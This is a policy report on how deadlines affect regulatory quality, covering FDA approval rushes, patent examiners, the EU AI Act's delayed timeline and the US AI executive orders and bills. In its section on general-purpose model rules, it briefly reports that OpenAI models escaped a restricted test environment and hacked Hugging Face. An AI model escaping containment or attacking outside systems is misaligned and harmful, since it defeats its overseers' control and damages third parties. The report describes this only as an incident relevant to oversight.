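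Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than other drugs approved in the same year for the same disease, in both the US and the EU. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reported side effects in the US, but only about 8% more in the EU, where the evidence for a difference was weak. The December effect was larger in busy Decembers. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, US reports per December drug were about 10% higher.

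This study avoids much of the difficulty in research on formal deadlines. A hard application naturally runs towards the end of a ten-month clock, but it has no particular reason to end in December. Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs had not spent unusually long under review and were no more novel than others. They also checked whether companies with risky drugs time their applications to reach reviewers in a busy December, by looking at drugs whose normal review would have ended in that month. These drugs had no more reported side effects than the rest, so the problem seems to come from when the FDA actually decided.

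The measure of harm is rough because anyone can report a suspected side effect, widely used drugs attract more reports, and a report does not prove that the drug was the cause. Adjusting for each drug's use in the United States did not change the findings. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and EU, but even the lower figure assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths. They also accept that quicker approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, although that would be a reason to relax reviews all year, not only before holidays.

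Repealing a deadline would therefore not remove haste, because officials set their own dates. It might even make bunching worse, because a review clock starts when each application arrives and so spreads due dates through the year, while the end of the year falls on the same date for every reviewer. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs an agency can approve in one month, or taking a second look in January at drugs approved in the December rush.

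A more flexible deadline might also help. The FDA can extend a goal only in certain cases, such as when a company submits major new data or fails to list a factory that needs inspection. The agency's proposed goals for 2028 to 2032 include a discretionary one-time extension, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A reviewer with doubts in the ninth month could then use the extension instead of approving the drug quickly, refusing it or missing the goal. But extensions could become routine, and the earlier peaks three months after each goal suggest that the rush might move to the later date. BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), from the biotechnology industry's trade association, says the proposal otherwise keeps the existing timelines. The FDA has to send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, and its authority to collect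 the fees expires that September, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives its examiners an average of about 19 hours to review each application. The allowance depends on the technology and the examiner's rank. Each promotion reduces it, and a senior examiner gets roughly half as long as a junior one for the same kind of application.

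In a 2017 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used these promotions to study the effect of time. Because they followed the same examiners from one rank to the next, differences between careful and careless examiners could not explain the results. After a promotion cut their time, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications as obvious and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

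Promoted examiners also have more experience, and some gain authority to approve applications without a supervisor's signature, which could raise the number of grants. But experience should make examiners better at spotting weak applications, so it is unlikely to explain why they search less. The study is good evidence that less time per case leads to more lenient decisions, and it measures time more directly than the drug studies do. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deadlines, because an examiner with a small time allowance is short of time on every application, while a drug reviewer may be short of time only as the deadline approaches.

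Drug reviewers and patent examiners both seem to err towards approval. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this happens at drug agencies because people can count approvals, and companies and patients protest against refusals, but nobody sees the harm that a refused drug would have done. In Downing's data, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

### Approving one AI model

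A government that had to approve each advanced AI model before release, as some members of Congress have proposed, would be in a similar position to the FDA. It would decide on one product at a time, relying heavily on evidence from a company that wants a quick answer. Reviewers would probably bunch approvals near the deadline and give those models less scrutiny.

The biggest difference is how long the review could last. At the latest doubling time, AI time horizons would grow four- to fivefold during even an eight-month priority review. A model might be obsolete before it reached the market, so a legislature would probably set a deadline of weeks. All the FDA evidence comes from deadlines of at least six months, and nobody can safely extrapolate from it to a deadline of 30 or 60 days.

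A short deadline could do more harm in AI review than in drug review. When a drug company applies to the FDA, it has usually spent five to ten years on human trials, and the reviewers mainly check the results. Tests of AI models are less settled. A reviewer may have to find out during the review whether a model can do something dangerous, and a model that fails to do it in a short test might succeed with better prompts or tools. Shortening an AI review could therefore reduce both the testing and the checking of results.

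Mistakes may also be harder to reverse with AI models than with drugs. The FDA can order a drug off the market, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that define it). A sensible scheme would give reviewers more time for models whose weights developers plan to release.

The drug programme offers some practical lessons for such a scheme:

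- **Money.** The 180-day limit did little by itself, while the goals that came with fees coincided with much faster reviews. An AI review office with a deadline and too few testers would face the same pressure to approve as an examiner with too few hours.
- **What happens at the deadline.** The FDA can miss a goal without the drug going on sale. If an AI law approved a model automatically when time ran out, a short-staffed office would let models through without deciding anything.
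- **Extensions.** One extension, with published reasons, would give reviewers an alternative to approving a model they have doubts about. The law would need to limit it, because companies would press for a quick decision and cautious officials might extend every review.
- **Follow-up.** Researchers could test the FDA's decisions only because the agency records approval dates and side effects. An AI regulator would need to collect reports of incidents from the start, and with only a handful of leading models a year it would take a long time to see a pattern.

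### Writing a general standard

These findings apply much less well to an agency writing one standard for all advanced models. The drug studies compare hundreds of decisions of the same kind, and approvals bunch near the FDA's goal dates because the agency takes them seriously. US agencies miss more than half of their statutory deadlines for rules, so officials writing a standard probably feel less pressure to meet the date. They do seem to hurry when a date is final, as they did with the rules they proposed at the end of the Bush administration.

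A standard also goes through public comment and White House review, where outsiders can catch mistakes before it takes effect. Outsiders see little of a drug application before the FDA decides, unless the FDA consults its advisers. If a regulator skips public comment to save time, as agencies with deadlines more often do, its standard loses that protection and becomes more like a rushed drug approval.

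A mistake in a safety standard also affects more products than a mistake in one approval, because a flawed test applies to every model that developers submit until the agency replaces it. A few extra weeks spent checking the test could therefore prevent many later errors. The drug evidence does not show how many extra weeks are worthwhile, because researchers have not measured how mistakes in a general rule depend on the time an agency had to write it.

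## The European Union's AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act is a large-scale attempt to set dates for AI rules years ahead. It came into force on August 1, 2024, and companies' duties were due to start in stages until August 2027. Before each stage, public bodies had to write guidelines, arrange technical standards or name supervisors, and much of that work was late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law, postponed the main rules on high-risk AI by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others. It took effect in July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start.

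The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. The dates for those rules did not change.

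### Which public bodies were late

Most of the dates in the table come from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. The dates for the first technical standard come from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. An asterisk marks a task for which the Act gave the public body no separate deadline. In those rows, the due date is the day companies' duties were supposed to start.

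| Task | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states list the bodies that protect fundamental rights | November 2024 | At different times in different countries | Varies |
| Guidelines on banned AI practices | February 2, 2025* | February 4, 2025 | 2 days |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | 69 days |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025* | July 2025 | None |
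| Member states name their supervisory authorities | August 2, 2025 | Unfinished in late July 2026 | Nearly a year or more |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2025 | Draft on September 26, 2025; no final text by late July 2026 | Nearly a year or more |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | Draft on May 19, 2026; consultation until July 23 | At least 171 days |
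| Guidelines on transparency, such as labelling AI content | August 2, 2026* | July 20, 2026 | None |
| First harmonised standard, on quality management | August 2, 2026* | In legal effect from October 14, 2026 | 73 days |
| Other harmonised standards for high-risk systems | August 2, 2026* | In preparation in September 2026 | Unfinished |
| Each member state opens a "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | Lawmakers moved the date to August 2, 2027 | 12 months |

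Five of these tasks had deadlines in the Act that have passed and that lawmakers have not moved: the lists of rights bodies, the code of practice, the supervisors, the incident guidance and the guidelines on high-risk systems. Public bodies met none of the five in full. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the poor record of US agencies in carrying out large and complicated new laws.

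Officials seem to have worked towards the dates that affected companies. The Commission issued its guidelines on banned practices two days after the bans began, and its guidelines on general-purpose models and transparency shortly before the duties they explain took effect. The code of practice missed its deadline but still came out 23 days before companies had to comply, instead of the three months originally planned. The guidelines on high-risk systems were due six months before companies needed them, so missing that date caused no immediate legal problem.

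Member states have been slower than the Commission. They had to name at least one authority to police the market and one to approve the organisations that assess high-risk systems, and give the Commission a single point of contact. In late July 2026, almost a year after the deadline, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had done all of this. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent provisional notifications. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without completing the paperwork, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that several had not appointed one for some kinds of AI system.

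### The guidelines that missed two dates

Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk, and so which companies face the heaviest duties. The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidance on applying it. A week before, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, signalled a delay and said the guidance needed to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Commission missed the deadline. Its new plan was to publish a revised draft later in February and perhaps adopt the final text in spring, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty*. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission did not publish the draft in February either.

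The draft came out on May 19, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. That was 106 days after the guidelines were originally due. The public could comment until July 23, so the final guidelines are at least five and a half months late.

The Commission is overdue on this task, and the Omnibus did not set a new deadline for it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed the rest of the high-risk rules but expressly excluded the paragraph that contains the February date. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 1, 2027 as the new deadline, but in the law that date applies to different guidance, on how the Act fits with product safety law.

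### Why the standards were late

A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for the Act. National members comment on a draft during the enquiry stage, then normally hold a formal vote. The European Commission then checks the published standard against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. Following a standard gives a company a presumption of compliance only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

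Lawmakers cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but did not explain in the Omnibus why the standards were late. In the newsletter post *What happened*, adamleonsmith gives several reasons. The Commission had asked for many complex standards on a tight timetable, and the standards bodies had limited resources. The committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting, had to reach consensus. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee could not simply adapt earlier work.

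These causes come mostly from the size and novelty of the job, so an earlier deadline would probably have helped little. More staff or a shorter list of standards might have helped more.

The approaching date did lead the standards bodies to change their procedure. In October 2025 they decided that a draft approved at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure to meet urgent demand for AI standards. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start as soon as the first was published. US agencies make a similar trade when they issue an interim final rule and take comments afterwards.

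Even so, only one standard was ready by the summer of 2026. EN 18286 sets out how companies should organise quality management, meaning the internal procedures they use to develop, document and maintain AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act, with others to follow on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The standards bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it gained legal effect on October 14. If the high-risk rules had started on August 2 as planned, companies would have had no standard they could rely on at that point.

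Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone on the committee benefited from the delay. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for the two standards bodies and the mix of experts on the committee. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

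### A date that depends on readiness

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025. Its plan, which Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, sets out, was to start the high-risk rules a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. If *R* is the date of that confirmation, the rules would have applied from:

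- *R* + 6 months or December 2, 2027, whichever came first, for Annex III systems
- *R* + 12 months or August 2, 2028, whichever came first, for Annex I systems

Parliament and the Council dropped *R* and kept the two outer dates. Parliament adopted the law on June 16, 2026, the Council adopted it on June 29, and it took effect on July 27.

The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the fixed dates give businesses more certainty but mean that the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission's plan would also have started the rules without standards once its outer dates arrived. The two versions differ only if the standards arrive early. For example, if the Commission had confirmed readiness on January 1, 2027, its plan would have started the Annex III rules on July 1, whereas the final law starts them in December 2027 in any case.

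Supporters of a readiness test argued that companies should not face a duty before they have a practical way to meet it. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on both standards and official guidance, because small companies are less able to work out how to comply on their own. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported linking the dates to readiness.

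The main argument for fixed dates is that companies can plan around them. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe preferred them even though it wanted a delay. Under a readiness test, a company would not know its date until the Commission acted, and might then have only six months. The Commission would also have to decide when the available tools were good enough, under opposing pressure from companies and campaigners. A test without an outer date would be worse, because anyone who disliked the rules and helped write the standards could postpone the rules by working slowly.

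The Act also shows a weakness of fixed dates. In 2024 lawmakers set a deadline of August 2026, then postponed it when public bodies fell behind. Companies may now expect another delay. Those that prepared early for August 2026 spent money sooner than they had to, while those that waited lost nothing. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, nobody could be sure which date would apply.

Hammer provisions in US law force agencies to act by attaching a consequence to missed deadlines. The AI Act's dates instead put the consequence on companies, which do not control when standards and supervisors are ready. In the Omnibus, lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but set no deadline for the standards and no penalty for delay.

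The new dates leave companies less time to prepare than they appear to. If the remaining standards also take 94 days to gain legal effect, the standards bodies would have to adopt them by about the end of February 2027 for Annex III companies to get the six months in the Commission's plan. Some guidance may leave them even less time. The Commission has until August 1, 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product safety law, and until September 2, three months before the Annex III rules start, to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale.

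### What the postponement costs

The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so lawmakers had little official evidence about the delay's possible harms. The consumer group BEUC objected to the delay, and charities and members of the public who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for it.

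Some effects of the 16-month delay will outlast it. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can go on selling new units of the same model. Systems that companies launch during the delay will therefore be exempt. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. The exemption may be short for software that developers redesign often, but it could last for years in a product that rarely changes.

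In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's problems lie in its design and that the Omnibus therefore "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She points, for example, to standards that have to work across fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, when a standard that suits one can be nearly meaningless in another. She also cites the shortage of organisations qualified to assess high-risk systems under several EU laws at once. The extra time could ease that shortage if more organisations qualify, but it will not make a single standard suit every field.

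### Why the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates

Companies that release new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, including through fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but by then newer models will probably have replaced most of the leading ones.

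The rules for general-purpose models needed much less preparation by other bodies than the high-risk rules did. Companies could use a code of practice, which does not go through the standards committee. In the Omnibus, lawmakers noted that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of compliance. That probably makes them easier to finish. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, so enforcement did not have to wait for 27 governments. The high-risk rules depended on standards, national supervisors and qualified assessors, and all three were late.

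The AI Office also had a year to prepare between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement, but it still began with a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September the *New York Times* reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes.

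Rules that take effect on time can also fail to cover serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could take action. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

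The code of practice, published 17 months ago, is also getting old. At the latest doubling time, AI time horizons grow about 26-fold in 17 months. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so its staff are at least following the changes.

### What the postponed rules assume about AI

Much of the high-risk regime depends on a system's intended purpose, which its provider defines. This suits a tool that ranks job applications better than it suits an AI agent, because an agent built on a general-purpose model can take on work its provider never listed. The rules are also designed for fairly stable systems, since a company assesses a system before sale and again after a significant change. A company that replaces the underlying model several times a year would have to decide each time whether the change was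 significant. The Act also requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, which gets harder when the system works through a long task with little help.

Lawmakers did little in the Omnibus to revisit these assumptions. They did not change the articles on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their changes to the articles on data, documentation and quality management mostly moved a provision or eased the burden on smaller companies. They mentioned agents once, in a new list of the kinds of AI that assessors can qualify to examine, which includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. That may lead to better-qualified assessors, but it adds no requirement for agents.

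According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidelines treat an agentic system as a whole, so a company cannot escape the high-risk rules by showing that each part does something minor. A provider that wants to keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk group must clearly exclude high-risk uses in all its documents and marketing, and a general ban in the terms of service is not enough.

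Lawmakers moved quickly when they saw a specific harm. The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including general systems that lack reasonable safeguards. The ban was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal, and it applied from December 2, 2026. The Commission had identified this gap in May 2026, in a review that the Act requires, but found no immediate need to change the list of high-risk uses.

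There is a good argument for leaving the main requirements alone, because they are general and the standards supply the detail. A standard finished in 2027 can reflect the AI of that year without any change to the law, so the delay could make the rules more current. That depends on when the committee settles each text. EN 18286 went out for comment in late 2025, about two years before the Annex III rules start, which is enough time for roughly seven doublings of the time horizon at the latest rate. A standard on a company's internal procedures can probably stay useful through that much change. A cybersecurity standard will go out of date much sooner, because it has to cover future attacks both by and on AI systems.

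## AI deadlines in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so most American AI deadlines apply to government agencies, not companies. Congress has set some by statute, and presidents have set many more through executive orders to the agencies they control. Agencies have met presidents' deadlines more reliably than Congress's, but mainly for internal tasks such as writing guidance, and only while the president who set the deadline was in office.

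### Three early mandates

In 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University made the first systematic check of whether agencies had met their AI requirements. They identified 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from President Trump's first term, one on American leadership in AI and one on the government's own use of it. Using public sources, they could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published a list of their AI uses, though some of those clearly used AI.

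Agencies could have met some requirements without publishing the work, so the true share was probably higher. A year later, GAO, which can inspect documents and interview officials, reviewed duties from the same statute and orders. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that 10 of the 22 civilian agencies with duties of their own had carried out all of them, and the other 12 only some. GAO counted agencies and the Stanford team counted requirements, so the figures are not directly comparable, but GAO did not find a much better record despite its greater access.

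Some of the worst delays were in offices that set policy for the whole government. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, had not written the guidance on buying and using AI that the 2020 act required. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, still had not created a job category for AI work by May 2024, more than three years after Congress asked for one.

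OMB's delay also held up the other agencies. According to GAO, the act gave each agency 180 days to publish its own AI plan, counted from the day OMB issued its guidance. A draft of that guidance was due in June 2021. The 180 days did not begin until OMB finished, so no agency could miss its deadline before then. A law that made each step of an AI standard depend on the one before would have the same problem.

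### The October 2023 order

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 contained more than 100 requirements, many due 30 to 540 days later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked 13 of them and found that agencies had fully carried out all 13. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, called it "a good news report", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. GAO officials said they had expected the result.

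GAO chose 13 requirements from the executive order on AI that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables, which left out most of the order. Three required officials to convene a group, four to issue guidance or instructions, and three to review or consider something. The other three concerned priorities and plans for hiring AI specialists. None placed a duty on AI developers. Offices within the Executive Office of the President were responsible for six of the 13.

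GAO also scored agencies on whether they had done each task, regardless of whether they had done it on time. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had until January 2024 to publish a framework for speeding up security approval of new cloud technology. It did so on June 27, about five months late, and GAO counted the task as fully implemented. The framework's first priority list covered chat interfaces, programming tools and image generators. It did not include agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which have since become a main use of leading models.

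The order's main demand on AI companies went less well. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. This task was much closer to writing an AI safety standard than any of the 13 tasks GAO checked.

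### One memorandum, two deadlines

OMB's guidance offers the best comparison of a statutory deadline with a presidential one, because both Congress and Biden ordered it. Congress set a deadline of June 2021 for a draft. Biden's order required the final text within 150 days, and OMB issued it on the last day, March 28, 2024, 33 months after Congress's deadline for the draft. By May, GAO judged that OMB had also met most of the statutory duty, although it had still not given agencies the template that the act required for their plans. The Biden administration, which was in office for all but the first few weeks after the act passed, missed Congress's deadline but met its own.

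One reason is probably that the White House checked on progress. The order set up a council, which met every four to six weeks, to coordinate the work and see that agencies did it on time. A task force on hiring met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. Congress had nothing comparable. A lawsuit over a missing memorandum was also unlikely, because its absence harms no particular person.

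The dates in an order may also be easier to meet because officials help to choose them. OMB normally reviews executive orders before the president signs them, so it would have seen its own deadline in advance and could have objected. Agencies that agree on a timetable with a court have the same advantage. AI had also become a much more prominent political issue by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and OMB might have written the guidance that year without any order. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a president's attention can help get a task done after an agency has missed a statutory deadline.

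That attention ends when the president leaves office. Trump's two first-term AI orders stayed in force under Biden, with the same legal status as Biden's own order. But as of mid-2024, several departments, including Commerce, Education and Homeland Security, had still not made the plans that GAO said the 2020 order required. Those plans were meant to bring each AI application into line with the order's principles or retire it. The Department of Health and Human Services had not sent GAO any update on its progress.

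### What happened to finished work

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as GAO recorded later that year. The order's longest deadline ran until April, so some tasks lost their legal basis before they were due. An order Trump signed on January 23 gave OMB 60 days to revise guidance it had already issued. OMB replaced that guidance, which had lasted just over a year, with two new memoranda on April 3, ten days late. Trump's order also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House published on the 181st day.

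The AI in Government Act remained in force throughout. It requires OMB to update its guidance every two years for a decade, whoever is president. The 2025 revision came well before the statutory date, prompted more by the change of administration than by the deadline. Other duties also remained, and ExecutiveGov's *New GAO Report Identifies 94 AI Requirements for Federal Agencies* describes GAO's 2025 count of the government-wide requirements in laws, orders and guidance.

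A legislature choosing between the two routes therefore has to weigh speed against permanence. An order can produce guidance within months, but the next president can withdraw the order on the first day in office. This lack of permanence would do more harm to rules on AI developers than it did to OMB's guidance, because companies would have less reason to invest in meeting a standard that might not survive an election. Repealing a statutory rule normally takes another round of notice and comment, which helps preserve good standards but also delays the removal of obsolete ones.

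### Orders on state AI laws

Trump's order of December 11, 2025, which was meant to limit state regulation of AI, set deadlines for harder tasks. By January 9, 2026, the Justice Department had created a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to a news report cited by the law firm Baker Botts. Agencies had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to take the next steps (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline*, 2026).

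Three of those steps were unfinished or unannounced six weeks later, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was supposed to explain how that law applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws. An FTC spokesman said the statement would come out "very soon". The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws and attach conditions about state AI regulation to federal broadband money. The White House published its recommendation for a national AI law in March, but Axios describes the four-page text as closer to a list of priorities than a plan.

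The difficulty of the work explains the missed deadlines better than a lack of presidential control does, since two of the three missed tasks belonged to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Axios points out that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive a court challenge. Convening a council carries no such legal risk. The broadband conditions covered about $21 billion, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website on AI regulation, so any state that lost money would have a strong reason to sue.

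The order also gave the Federal Communications Commission 90 days to consider a national reporting standard for AI, with the period starting only after Commerce had identified the state laws. Commerce missed its own deadline and so postponed the commission's, as OMB had done to a later deadline under the 2020 act.

The table puts these tasks beside the earlier ones.

| Who set the date | Task | Due | Done |
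|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2020 | OMB drafts guidance on federal use of AI | June 2021 | Final text on March 28, 2024 |
| Biden, October 2023 | White House convenes a task force on AI hiring | December 2023 | November 17, 2023 |
| Biden, October 2023 | OMB convenes agencies' chief AI officers | December 2023 | December 12, 2023 |
| Biden, October 2023 | Framework for approving new cloud technology | January 2024 | June 27, 2024 |
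| Biden, October 2023 | OMB issues guidance on federal use of AI | March 2024 | March 28, 2024 |
| Trump, January 2025 | OMB revises that guidance | March 24, 2025 | April 3, 2025 |
| Trump, January 2025 | Advisers write an AI action plan | July 22, 2025 | Published July 23, 2025 |
| Trump, December 2025 | FTC explains how its law applies to AI models | March 11, 2026 | Not by April 24, 2026 |
| Trump, December 2025 | Commerce identifies "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not by April 24, 2026 |
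| Trump, December 2025 | Commerce sets conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not by April 24, 2026 |

A 90-day limit is attractive for AI because it is shorter than the latest doubling time. In these cases, agencies met limits of that length when they only had to organise themselves or advise each other, but missed them when the work could affect people outside the federal government, as a binding AI standard would.

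### Colorado's postponed law

The state laws that the December 2025 order criticised include Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024. The Act requires companies that develop or use AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These duties were to start on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025, after failing to agree on changes to the law, legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026.

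The postponement resembles the EU's. A distant effective date makes a contested law easier to pass, because opponents can hope to change it before then. As the date approaches, companies press harder for changes, and if legislators cannot agree on any, they can still delay the law.

Colorado's five-month delay was much shorter than the EU's 16-month delay, but still longer than the latest doubling time. A missed federal deadline also made it harder for the state to plan its own rules, because without Commerce's review, Colorado could not know whether keeping its law would cost it broadband money.

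### Duties in defence law

Congress also writes AI duties into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. The act for 2023 included measures to encourage federal use of AI, and the act for 2026 covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Because some of this work is secret, outsiders have trouble checking whether the Defense Department does it on time.

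GAO's reviews of the department suggest what happens without a deadline. In June 2023 GAO reported that the department had no general guidance on buying AI and no timeline for writing any. By November, according to GAO's next review, the department had acted on none of its recommendations. In December 2023 GAO found that the department also had no timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and its recommendations on this were still open the following August. The OMB guidance had a statutory deadline and was also very late, so a deadline alone might not have helped. But Congress can more easily question an agency about a missed deadline than about work it never scheduled.

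### Dates that companies accept

The newest American AI deadlines apply to companies, but no law imposes them. On December 3, 2026, the chairs of the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on dates for four goals in a nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

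Four weeks is about a quarter of the time it takes the time horizon to double, and far shorter than any rulemaking. The accord can move that fast because companies can hire an auditor without first publishing proposals or answering comments. The task due on the first date is also easy. An outsider can check whether a company has an auditor, but having one does not establish what the auditor may examine or whether the company must act on the findings.

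The January date for control standards will be a better test, because meeting it requires deciding which safeguards are good enough. Companies that help set their own standard may choose one they already meet. No court can enforce a nonbinding accord, so compliance depends on public attention and on how much the companies value good relations with the White House. Those pressures are similar to the ones that made agencies meet Biden's dates, and they could disappear as quickly.

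### The bills before Congress

Congress has struggled to pass any AI law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A statutory deadline can't shorten this delay because it starts running only when the law passes.

By early December there were three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the regulator would have to prepare before its powers could work:

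- **The FRONTIER Act** has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to write. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July. It would have set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it.
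- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the models, so the scheme would need enough qualified verifiers before it could start. The EU's high-risk rules ran into a shortage of qualified assessors.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The regulator would have to write the standards and recruit people able to test the leading models.

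The SAFE draft has the clearest timetable. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this the draft's biggest problem.

The wait would be longer in practice, because bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. If Congress passed the SAFE draft on July 1, 2027, most of its measures would start on January 1, 2029, about 25 months from now. If AI time horizons kept doubling at the latest rate, they would by then be roughly 120 times as long as they are today.

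That date also falls less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. The new administration would decide how strictly to apply the standards if Commerce finished them on time, and whether to finish them at all if Commerce were late, as agencies usually are. Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican is president, and agencies have tended to write rules more slowly when the parties share power. A 12-month limit would leave more time for delays before the handover but raise the risk of an empty or badly tested standard.

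The emergency power is the best part of the timetable because it lets the government respond to a dangerous model in the first week, before any rule is ready. But the Secretary would have to recognise the danger, and if the evaluators arrive only after 18 months, the evidence until then would come mainly from the companies or outside researchers. Congress could pay a small team of government testers to start examining models earlier, without waiting for a full set of standards.

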